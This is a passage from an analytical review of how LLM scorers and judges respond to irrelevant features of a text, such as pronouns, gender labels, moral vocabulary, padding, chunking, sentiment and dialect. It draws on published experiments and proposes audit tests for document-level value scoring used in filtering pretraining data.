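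Changing the prompt alone can have an effect this large. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after, 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts changed. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that precedes the user's, changed 22.5%. An auditor comparing two versions of a document should therefore use an identical scoring prompt for both.

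The persuasion edits change more than style, since each adds a claim. Surprisingly, adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Reporting that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points. The first result is weak evidence that writers gain little by declaring their own conduct acceptable. It doesn't settle whether the defence of cruelty would benefit from its moral vocabulary, because the added remark names no virtue.

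Verdicts were least stable where blame was unclear. Across all the edits, 54.0% of the model's verdicts changed when the original verdict was that no one was at fault, 50.6% when it was that everyone was, and 8.9% when it was that only the other party was.

### Pronouns and gender labels

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, isolated grammatical person more carefully. They took 550 sentences about what someone deserves, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." Half were reasonable claims and half were not. The team wrote 26 variants of each, changing "I" to another pronoun or a name, or adding a label such as "as a woman". Nine models from six families then marked all 14,850 sentences, including the originals, as fair or unfair.

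Most models marked third-person sentences as fair most often and second-person sentences least often. The gap between the two was 36 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine models, marked second-person sentences as fair 9.8 points less often than the rest. Most models also marked sentences with plural subjects as fair slightly less often than those with singular subjects.

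Gender labels often had larger effects. Models generally favoured sentences about non-binary people, followed by women and then men. The gap between the non-binary and male labels was 9.8 points for GPT-4o Mini and 29.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The reported gap for Grok 4 is also 29.5 points, so one of those two figures may be a copying error. Many of the additional "fair" verdicts were wrong. In five models, accuracy was 4 to 9 points higher with the female label than with the non-binary one.

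These edits arguably change the substance as well as the wording. Changing "I deserve a raise" to "you deserve a raise" can turn a demand into encouragement. A phrase such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise" adds a fact and draws attention to it. Fernandes and colleagues did not ask people to judge the variants, so we don't know how much the same edits would change human judgments. The models' average accuracy was only 53% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. Judgments that are close to guesses may be easy to change, as with the unclear Reddit dilemmas.

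Fernandes and colleagues suggest that models learn to penalize the second person because "you" often appears in commands and confrontations, but they did not test this. If the bias also affects document scores, the abuse account could score lower because of its last sentence, which addresses the reader directly and contains the account's most useful advice.

### Removing the moral words

If a model relies on moral vocabulary, it should do worse when a text keeps its morally relevant facts but loses words such as "steal". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this. They asked six models and a group of ordinary people to list the morally relevant features of short stories, and nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 stories from published research, four of the six models did significantly better than the ordinary people.

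In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details. In one story, people at a New York station sometimes hold an emergency exit open so that someone else "can enter without paying". The story doesn't describe this as theft or fare-dodging. On 12 such stories, three models did significantly worse than ordinary people, and none did significantly better.

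The drop was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated chance of beating an ordinary person's answer fell from about 53% to 41%. Missing vocabulary is only one possible reason. The second experiment also used new stories with distracting details, and its human answers came from a different group of people. For each story, the team used only the best human answer, which makes it harder to compare the models with people in general.

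In a later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, several of the same researchers kept the moral words but diluted them with irrelevant details (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They used 1,000 generated stories of about 100 words and had GPT-5.4 add the details without changing the existing text. They accepted a new version only if it had a lower ratio of moral to non-moral words, measured with the eMFD, the crowd-sourced moral dictionary. In other conditions, they placed an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat before the story.

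Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each version. The number of features often changed, but their meaning seemed to stay much the same. The average similarity, measured with an embedding model, was 0.80 to 0.86 between lists for the original and edited stories, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 between lists for unrelated stories. Kilov and colleagues therefore drew a more favourable conclusion than the one drawn from the 2025 experiments.

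However, similarity to an unrelated story is a weak baseline. Suppose a model lists five features for the original story. Four have a close match in the second list, with a similarity of 0.85. The fifth has disappeared, so its nearest match is another feature of the same story, with a similarity of 0.65. The average would be 0.81, within the range the team observed. The result shows that the models kept track of the stories, but they may still have missed some morally relevant features. A model that relied on the original moral words could also have done well, since those words were still there.

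The opposite test keeps most of the words and changes the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 one-sentence descriptions of conduct. The table gives average moral ratings for four of them before and after the change, on a scale from about −4 (most negative) to about 4 (most positive).

| Change to the sentence | People | GPT-4o-mini |
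|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Someone closes a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Someone pays debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Someone breaks a wounded fighter's hand to get information → takes the hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

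In the first three cases, people's ratings changed by about three points or more, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. The model's rating of the beard sentence stayed the same when "shame" disappeared, so it was not simply counting moral words. It may have responded to the sentence's resemblance to the original, which comes from published research, or mistaken "shave" for a typing error. In the fourth case, its rating changed slightly more than people's did.

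GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but *Safety Pretraining* trained its classifier on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. If GPT-4o-mini also overlooks small changes in longer texts, it could give the defence of cruelty nearly the same score after someone changed "will withhold" to "will never withhold". None of these experiments measures the effect of moral vocabulary alone. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) did test a single word, but inside models, and found that the components it had linked to moral judgments did not depend on the word "morally".

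### Why web documents may give different results

Grammatical errors and changes to the price of a background object barely affected the moral ratings of prompted chat models. Of these edits, grammatical errors are the closest to a change in polish. Irrelevant details changed a few verdicts, while new pronouns, gender labels and complete retellings changed many more. There are several reasons to expect different results for web documents.

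The sentences in *Value Entanglement* mostly describe extreme acts. Almost anyone can tell that donating a kidney is good and selling fake cancer medicine is bad, even when the grammar is poor. Most web pages are less clear-cut. A scorer has to decide what a product review or a political argument conveys about values, and the Reddit results suggest that irrelevant features matter more when the right answer is uncertain.

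Cho and colleagues' task also differs from document scoring because their models rated an action, which stays the same even when someone describes it badly. A document rubric covers the text as a whole, so the quality of the writing has more opportunity to affect a scorer's judgment.

Greater length could either weaken or strengthen the influence of irrelevant features on moral ratings. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues placed unrelated anecdotes, averaging 941 characters, before moral questions. For questions averaging 57 characters, an unpleasant anecdote made Qwen3 4B over 20 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong. For Reddit dilemmas averaging 2,158 characters, the effects were less consistent, and the largest increase in verdicts that blamed everyone was 7 points, in Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4.1 showed no significant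 change on either set. A longer text may therefore dilute a single irrelevant passage, but it also contains more of any feature that runs throughout, as dialect, poor spelling or direct address to the reader can.

The type of scorer may matter most. These teams tested chat models with prompts, but developers usually score a full corpus with a distilled classifier. Unlike a chat model that is explicitly told to judge morality, a classifier only learns to copy scores. It could come to treat misspelling and other marks of a forum post as signs of harm, even if the model that supplied the scores ignored them. To test this, someone would have to correct the spelling in a few hundred harmless forum posts and score both versions with the classifier itself.

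## Length and verbosity

A document's value score can change with its length for three reasons. A longer document has room for more substance, so it may deserve a different score. A scorer may also raise or lower a score because of padding, meaning extra words that don't change the conduct, claims, reasons or attitudes in the document. Finally, the scoring procedure may depend on length, for example when a classifier reads only the beginning of a long document. Only the response to padding is a surface shortcut, but the procedure can distort scores even if the scorer doesn't favor long or short documents.

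### When longer texts contain more

Essay scoring, like document scoring, rates one text at a time against a rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured how closely scores from human raters and from the open model Llama 3.1 70B followed word count in three essay collections.

| Collection | Correlation of human scores with length | Correlation of model scores with length |
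|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, one overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, three separate qualities | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, six separate qualities | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The first row is no evidence that the model resists verbosity, though Kucia and colleagues conclude from it that the model is less sensitive to verbosity than people are. The model agreed only moderately with the human raters, and disagreement of any kind weakens the correlation with length. The paper's agreement figures for ASAP 2.0 imply a correlation of about 0.6 between model and human scores. If the model's scores followed length only as far as they followed the human scores, they would correlate with length at about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. The actual correlation is slightly higher, at 0.47.

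By the same reasoning, the model's correlations in the other two collections should be well below the human ones, but they are not. In those collections, the model's scores follow length, or something correlated with it, more closely than the human scores do. For example, students who write more may also write more fluently, and the model may give fluency more weight than human raters do.

*MMReview* (2025) found that language models reviewing research papers gave higher scores to longer ones, and that the increase did not match human reviewers' judgments well. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges gave longer answers higher ratings on every quality they rated. Neither result shows that the models reward padding, because a longer paper may report more experiments. One 2024 analysis, summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), concluded that longer answers win comparisons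 mainly because they contain more information.

The same ambiguity applies to harm scores, except that a longer page can score worse. *Safety Pretraining* uses a rubric that scores a page by its worst passage, so a longer page has more passages that could justify a high harm score. To isolate the effect of padding, a test has to add words without adding substance.

### Padded and shortened answers

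*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* recounts early findings that GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, and that reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. On simple problems, GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five later models with two kinds of answer pairs. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and then expanded each one without adding new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should therefore call each pair a tie. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

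For the other test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

The Claude model was the 14 May 2025 version of Sonnet 4, and the Llama model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Soumik called Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o by general names that providers can redirect to newer versions, so their exact versions are uncertain. The experiments ran from April to June 2025.

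| Judge | Verbosity score, plain prompt | Verbosity score, step-by-step prompt | Verbosity score, combined method | Correct on shortened pairs, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

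With the plain prompt, three judges leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. The sample is small, and Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one (−0.12), which could easily be chance. Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one (+0.44).

The scores are harder to interpret because in 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was actually longer. A judge that always chose the expansion, whatever its length, would therefore score (34 − 16) ÷ 50, or +0.36. A preference for the expansions could account for Flash's +0.24, especially since Flash wrote them and might favour its own writing. It can't fully account for the scores of Llama and Gemini Pro.

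All five judges usually picked the complete answer in the shortened pairs, but a judge that always chose the longer text would get every one of these pairs right. A preference for length would explain both results for the three judges that favoured padding, so their high accuracy on the shortened pairs doesn't rule out a pure length effect in the padded pairs, contrary to the abstract. The two results together are more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which chose the longer answer when it was better but showed no clear preference for it when it was only padded.

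### Methods that improved agreement but not verbosity

Soumik also compared the plain prompt with eight ways of reducing judges' biases. The main results cover four of them:

- asking twice with the answers in opposite orders, and recording a tie if the verdicts differ;
- asking for scores on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict;
- combining all three.

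The other four used repeated votes by one model, votes by different models, a reference answer, or a larger combination of methods.

Soumik measured how often the judges agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a standard test set. Testing four methods on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, and about one of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Five improvements were significant before correction for multiple tests, and three remained significant after it in Soumik's main analysis. The combined method raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and step-by-step analysis raised Claude's to 65.2%. With a simpler test, only the two gains from the combined method remained significant after correction, which is probably why some passages of the paper give the total as two.

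The step-by-step and combined methods raised the verbosity score in eight of the ten cases in the table and lowered it in only one, so these improvements did not come from reducing verbosity bias. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 with the combined method. A model can agree with people more and also prefer longer answers more strongly, since people often choose longer answers too.

How well the methods worked also depended on the task. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%. Presenting each pair in both orders lowered agreement for all five judges, significantly for three of them after correction, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

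Formatting had a larger effect than length. Every judge except GPT-4o strongly favoured markdown with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An audit of length should therefore keep the layout fixed, since judges could otherwise reward padding because it is formatted as a list.

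### Newer judges often punish padding

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 models as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. For each of 500 maths and science questions, it took two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded one of them.

When Lukassen and colleagues padded the clearer answer, all five judges switched to the other answer noticeably more often than they changed their verdicts when the same prompt was repeated. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding instead. The experiment was based on a benchmark that pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding does well on it. Lukassen and colleagues found the newer judges' bias only because they also padded the better answer.

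The judges had instructions to ignore length, but padding can make an answer less clear as well as longer, so penalising it may be reasonable when the task is to pick the better answer. Penalising it in a value score would be a mistake, because Dan's repair of the boiler is just as kind when a rambling neighbour describes it.

Reward models, which score each answer separately, also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a language model to make solutions to school maths problems at least two to three times longer without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

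| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The model built on DeBERTa did far better when the correct solution was the long one, and the other four did better when the correct solution was concise. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new scorer favours length, or reuse a correction measured on another model.

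*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published test to rating one document, because its judges scored single answers from 1 to 10. One edit slightly lengthened the answers by adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases, and human raters confirmed that the rewriting preserved quality. Across 4,500 questions from nine sources, this edit raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.16 points. The increase is about a tenth of the scores' standard deviation, so few documents would cross a cutoff because of it. But the study doesn't show how the effect grows when a text becomes several times longer.

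### Comparisons that don't use padding

Other recent studies compared judges' verdicts on answers that already differed in length. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested 12 models as judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, while people chose it 60.2% of the time.

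For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the answers' lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. As Mikhailov and colleagues note, length and content vary together in these pairs, so the gap may not come from verbosity itself. The gap was 6.5 points when the judges were asked which answer sounded more human, and 1.4 points when they were asked which was more relevant to the request. The results give little information about safety, where people called 94.6% of the pairs a tie.

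Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a much more reassuring result. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. They suggest that verbosity bias has become much smaller, but warn that they used only one set of instructions.

This result is hard to reconcile with the others. The correlation was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test. The figures are also suspiciously small, because with 2,391 pairs, chance would often produce correlations of 0.02 or more in either direction. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, and if the calculation did not reverse the length difference along with the order, any preference for length would cancel out. Whatever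 the cause, a near-zero correlation on ordinary answers is weaker evidence than a direct test with padding, because even a good judge should choose longer answers more often if they tend to be better.

### Cutting, averaging and taking the highest score

Many small classifiers can read only about 512 tokens at once, or roughly 400 English words. To score a longer document, developers commonly cut it off at the limit, or divide it into chunks and either average the chunk scores or take the highest. Scores in the table range from 0 to 5, and a high score means harmful.

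| Chunks in the document | Share read if cut off after one chunk | Average score if one chunk gets 5 and the rest get 0 | Chance of at least one false alarm, at 2% per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.1 | 64% |

Truncating a document removes whatever comes late. If a defence of cruelty came after 600 words of harmless family memories, the classifier would never see it. Ormerod and Kehat (2025) raise a related objection for essay scoring in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*: a model can't judge how an essay is organised if it sees only part of it. Scoring with a value rubric has a similar problem, because a writer may describe cruelty at length before condemning it.

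*Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring* (Hua, 2025) used generative models to summarise long essays and prompts to score them. Agreement with human scores rose from 0.822 to 0.888, where 1 is perfect agreement. The new method replaced the scoring model as well as removing the 512-token limit, so the limit may account for only part of the gain. Summarising would be risky when scoring documents for values, because a summary can leave out the one sentence that matters or change the writer's tone.

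Averaging uses the whole document but dilutes short passages. One chunk of criminal instructions gives a five-chunk document an average of 1.0 and a fifty-chunk document an average of 0.1. Short documents are also more likely to get extreme averages, even when the scorer's errors are unbiased. Suppose all documents deserve the same score and each chunk's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 16% of one-chunk documents will score at least 1 point too high. The average of four chunks has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so only 2.3% of four-chunk documents will score that much too high. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring documents would select mostly short ones, purely because of noise.

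Taking the highest chunk score has the opposite effect, since long harmless documents get more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% for a document of five chunks and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% for one of fifty. To keep the false alarm rate for a fifty-chunk document at 2%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 2,500.

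Errors in the same document are probably not independent. A medical page whose vocabulary sets off one false alarm is likely to set off several, so false alarms would be concentrated in fewer documents. The true false-alarm rate for a fifty-chunk document would then be somewhere between 2%, the rate for a single chunk, and 64%. An auditor can measure it by scoring long documents that people have checked and found harmless.

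Giving a document the score of its highest-scoring passage still makes sense when searching for instructions for a crime, where one passage is enough to make a document dangerous. It makes less sense on a scale where high means good, because one fine paragraph about compassion could give a long and otherwise cruel document a top score.

Dividing a document also separates passages from their context. If a court report quotes a threat in one chunk and records the conviction in the next, the first chunk may look like just a threat. Under the highest-score rule, its score becomes the score for the whole report.

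### How published document scorers handle long texts

Published scorers use different methods, so length can affect their scores in different directions. The distilled classifier in *Safety Pretraining* takes the highest chunk score. Wettig and colleagues trained their rating model only on short texts, so they average its scores across segments, giving longer segments more weight. Averaging dilutes the score of any one segment, but only mildly here, because they had already divided their corpus into sequences of 1,024 tokens and each rating averages only about two segments.

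Idahl and colleagues avoid splitting most documents into chunks by using models that can process about 64,000 tokens at once. They chose this type of model partly because it handles long documents. They also rate information density separately, and it should be low for a padded page, so an auditor could check whether safety ratings differ between dense and repetitive pages with similar amounts of content. Any difference would only be a correlation.

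Reading the whole text removes the errors caused by cutting and combining, but it doesn't prevent a preference for length. The models in *MMReview* gave higher scores to longer papers whether they were given the text or images of the pages.

### Why a web page is not an answer

Most tests of padding use answers to a question, and the question indicates how much text is needed. Three paragraphs are too many if someone asks for the capital of France. A web page has no such question, so a scorer has less basis for recognising padding. It also has less reason to reward thoroughness, because length can make an answer more helpful but doesn't by itself make conduct kinder.

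A judge that compares two answers can also compare their lengths, while a document scorer applies the rubric to a single page. This might reduce the influence of length, but single ratings can also be noisier than comparisons, as Wettig and colleagues found for writing style.

The effect of a length bias also depends on how much the texts vary in length. In the tests described here, padding usually made an answer up to about three times longer, while one web page can easily be 64 times as long as another. If each doubling of length raised a score by 0.05 points, a page of 12,800 words would score 0.3 points higher than one of 200 words, because it is six doublings longer. A bias too small to notice in a test of chatbot answers could therefore change which documents a developer keeps.

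### A padding test for documents

The rewriting test described earlier can answer this question if it separates the effect of padding from the effect of the scoring procedure. The auditor would choose several hundred documents of different lengths, half with good values and half with bad, and have one model write five versions of each.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reworded at the same length | Shows the rewriter's side effects; the other versions are compared with this one |
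| Padding spread through the text, doubling its length | Tests the response to padding |
| The same amount of padding in a block at the start | Tests whether the scorer misses the end of the document |
| The same amount of padding in a block at the end | Shows the effect of a block of padding when the original text still comes first |
| New conduct, claims or reasons added, doubling the length | Tests whether the scorer responds to additional substance |

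Padding has to be as neutral as possible. A padded version of the kind act could begin, "It was on Friday that the boiler broke. The boiler belonged to Mrs Okafor, and Friday was the day on which it stopped working." Adding that Dan gave up his whole evening would add a new reason to praise him. Readers need to check the padded versions blind, as with any other style-only rewrite.

The auditor should report results for good and bad documents separately. Padding could dilute whatever the scorer responds to, which would lower the scores of good documents and raise those of bad ones, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.

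For a classifier that works in chunks, the auditor should save every chunk's score as well as the final one. If padding raises a harmless document's final score but leaves its average chunk score unchanged, the cause is the rule for combining chunks, and a different rule could fix it. If the chunks themselves score differently, changing the rule won't be enough. If the score changes only when the padding comes first, the classifier is probably cutting off the end of the text.

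Some chatbot evaluations and one benchmark of moral reasoning statistically correct their results for length, as described later. Without a test like this one, applying such a correction to documents could also remove the part of a longer document's score that is justified.

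## Positive sentiment and moralizing tone

Tone is harder than length to separate from what a writer thinks, because it often shows what the writer approves of. A scorer that relies on sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) could still misread the writer's values. It could also be misled by a moralizing tone, in which a writer appeals to values to tell people what they should do or think.

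### Good values in negative words

It is hard to testify about abuse without negative wording. The abuse account describes being hit and locked in. The defence of cruelty is full of pleasant words such as "compassion", "gratitude" and "dignity", so a sentiment scorer would rank it above the abuse account. Propaganda is often cheerful too. A brochure for a forced-labour camp, for example, might describe clean dormitories and smiling workers.

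The values in a document depend on what the writer approves of or condemns. Condemning cruelty is good and approving of it is bad, but sentiment indicates at most whether writers approve or condemn, not what they approve of or condemn.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pages, 800 are about kindness and 200 are about cruelty. On both topics, nine in ten writers have the right attitude, and every writer uses positive words to approve and negative words to condemn. A scorer that responded only to sentiment would score all 800 pages on kindness correctly and get all 200 on cruelty wrong. Its 80% accuracy would look respectable, even though it would reject the 180 pages that condemn cruelty and keep the 20 that approve of it.

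### What survey ratings show about sentiment keywords

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, measured how a model's accuracy varies with the sentiment words in a text. They used about 10,000 surveys in which baseball fans rated their experience at a game from 0 to 10 and wrote comments about it. GPT models predicted the ratings from the comments alone. The table shows how often GPT 4.1's prediction was within one point of the fan's rating.

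| Sentiment keywords in the comment | Surveys | Basic prompt | Customized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 83% | 86% |
| Both | 767 | 68% | 68% |
| None | 4,189 | 55% | 58% |
| Negative only | 801 | 42% | 44% |

A model that relied on keywords could produce this pattern. If negative words lowered its predictions regardless of context, most of its large errors would be underestimates. With the customized prompt, 86% of the predictions that missed by two points or more were below the fan's rating.

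But the pattern has other possible causes. Nearly half of the fans gave a 9 or 10, so guessing 9 every time, without reading the comments, would be within one point for 65% of fans, compared with 69% for the model. (The comments did improve the model's predictions, since its average error was 1.22 points, compared with 1.96 for always guessing 9.) Comments with only positive words probably came mostly from fans who gave high ratings, which would make those ratings easy to predict by almost any method.

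The comments also leave out information that readers can't recover. One fan gave the game a 9 but began the comment with a complaint about a single incident, and the model predicted 2. A person who saw only that comment might well have guessed low also, but Hong and colleagues did not ask human readers to make predictions for comparison. They argue that fans comment on what stood out but rate the whole day.

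At least one error suggests that the model was not relying on keywords. A fan who gave a 10 wrote, "I appreciated waiting in the long concession lines", and said they had "loved" the strain in their neck. The model predicted 3, so it seems to have responded to the sarcasm rather than the positive words.

The prompt comparison doesn't establish whether the model is biased against negative wording. The customized prompt told the model to prioritize any overall verdict in the comment, to weigh positives against negatives otherwise, and not to over-penalize a minor complaint in a strongly positive comment. It raised overall accuracy from 67% to 69%. Hong and colleagues believe that it corrected a bias against negative wording. If so, it should have helped most with comments that mix praise and complaint, but accuracy on those stayed at 68%, while it rose by 3 percentage points on comments with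 no keywords. The prompt may have raised predictions in general, because the average shortfall shrank from 0.96 to 0.83 points. Changing the model didn't improve accuracy. With the customized prompt, GPT 5.2 was within one point 67% of the time and GPT 4.1-mini 61%.

Hong and colleagues did not test whether the words caused the errors. They suggest rewriting the comments to emphasize or downplay the complaints, which would be a version of the style-only test. An easier first check for value scores is to compare documents that people rated the same. If the model gives lower scores to the ones with negative words, the uneven spread of ratings can't be the reason.

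### Toxicity classifiers, identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers, built to find abusive comments, have a longer record of mistaking words for attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews that history. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers could wrongly treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if it appeared unusually often in abusive training examples. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the human labels, because annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

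Joking insults caused similar problems. In a 2021 study, a widely used toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens often used friendly mock rudeness to prepare each other for real hostility.

Classifiers can learn that a rude word is harmless if their training data contains enough harmless examples. In another 2021 study, four models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group.

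Newer systems are better at this but still make many such errors. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. The hateful sentences in the test contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate on the surface, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to object to it. These are the English results.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
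|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The last three are guard models, language models trained to flag unsafe content. They recognised far more of the hateful sentences than the older methods did. PolyGuard is better than its result suggests, because its standard threshold is so low that it flags most of the harmless sentences along with nearly all the hateful ones. It ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones better than the other four methods, with an AUC of 0.87. The toxicity classifier's AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Individual English-speaking annotators averaged 99% accuracy across the two kinds of sentence.

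The errors most relevant to value scores involve counter-speech, which repeats or refers to hate to oppose it. The smallest guard model flagged about 65% of counter-speech. The abuse account is similar, since it describes harm in order to help people escape it. However, developers designed the guard models to check requests to chatbots, so Sabadin and colleagues tested them outside their intended use. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds moderation systems based on behaviour, the approach they favour in the paper.

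Dialect can also affect which web pages end up in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American Language and in mainstream white American English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. But the team had identified those pages with a classifier, keeping the ones it gave a probability of at least 80%. When native speakers checked pages from another web corpus that met the same threshold, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. This weakens the result as evidence of a dialect penalty.

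Paired texts give better evidence because both versions have the same content. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences less often on texts in African American Language than on their mainstream counterparts, with accuracy 4% lower on average, and frequently preferred the mainstream versions. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, however, grammatical errors barely changed moral ratings. Dialect may have a different effect from ordinary mistakes, or reward models may respond to it in a way that models asked about morality do not. Nobody seems to have tested moral ratings of the same document in two dialects.

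### Invoking a value and mentioning one

A page can contain many moral words without urging anything on its readers. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, separate passages that invoke a value from those that only mention one. In their scheme, a passage moralizes if it meets three conditions:

- it refers to a moral value;
- it makes a demand, openly or by implication;
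- it uses the value to support the demand.

"We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" meets all three. A description of researchers collecting data on child poverty does not, because it contains no call to action.

The team collected 11,503 short German passages, each containing at least one word from a moral dictionary of about 3,000 entries. Only 21% of the passages moralized. The share was 36% in parliamentary debates, 12% in court reports and under 6% in non-fiction books. A scorer that treated moral words as a sign of moralizing would misjudge most of these passages and do worst on factual writing.

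The prompt heavily affected how well models recognised the difference. The published figures imply the following results for Cohere's Command A, the most accurate of the five models.

| Prompt | Moralizing passages caught | Neutral passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 97% | 64% |
| Detailed instructions, with an explanation required | 79% | 20% |

With minimal instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged nearly nine in ten neutral passages as moralizing. Every passage contained a moral word, so a model that responded to those words would produce about the same result. The detailed prompts defined moralizing and described neutral uses of moral vocabulary. Adding worked examples or asking for explanations did not consistently help.

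Becker and colleagues looked more closely at 150 passages. The models labelled 59% of them as moralizing, the project's experts 38%, and its student assistants under a quarter. Across all prompts, the models together produced 729 false alarms and 85 misses. Some false alarms came from neutral uses of words like "duty" and "responsibility", including in quotations, while others were borderline or lacked context. The misses often involved implied demands, such as a complaint about unequal pay with no statement of what should change.

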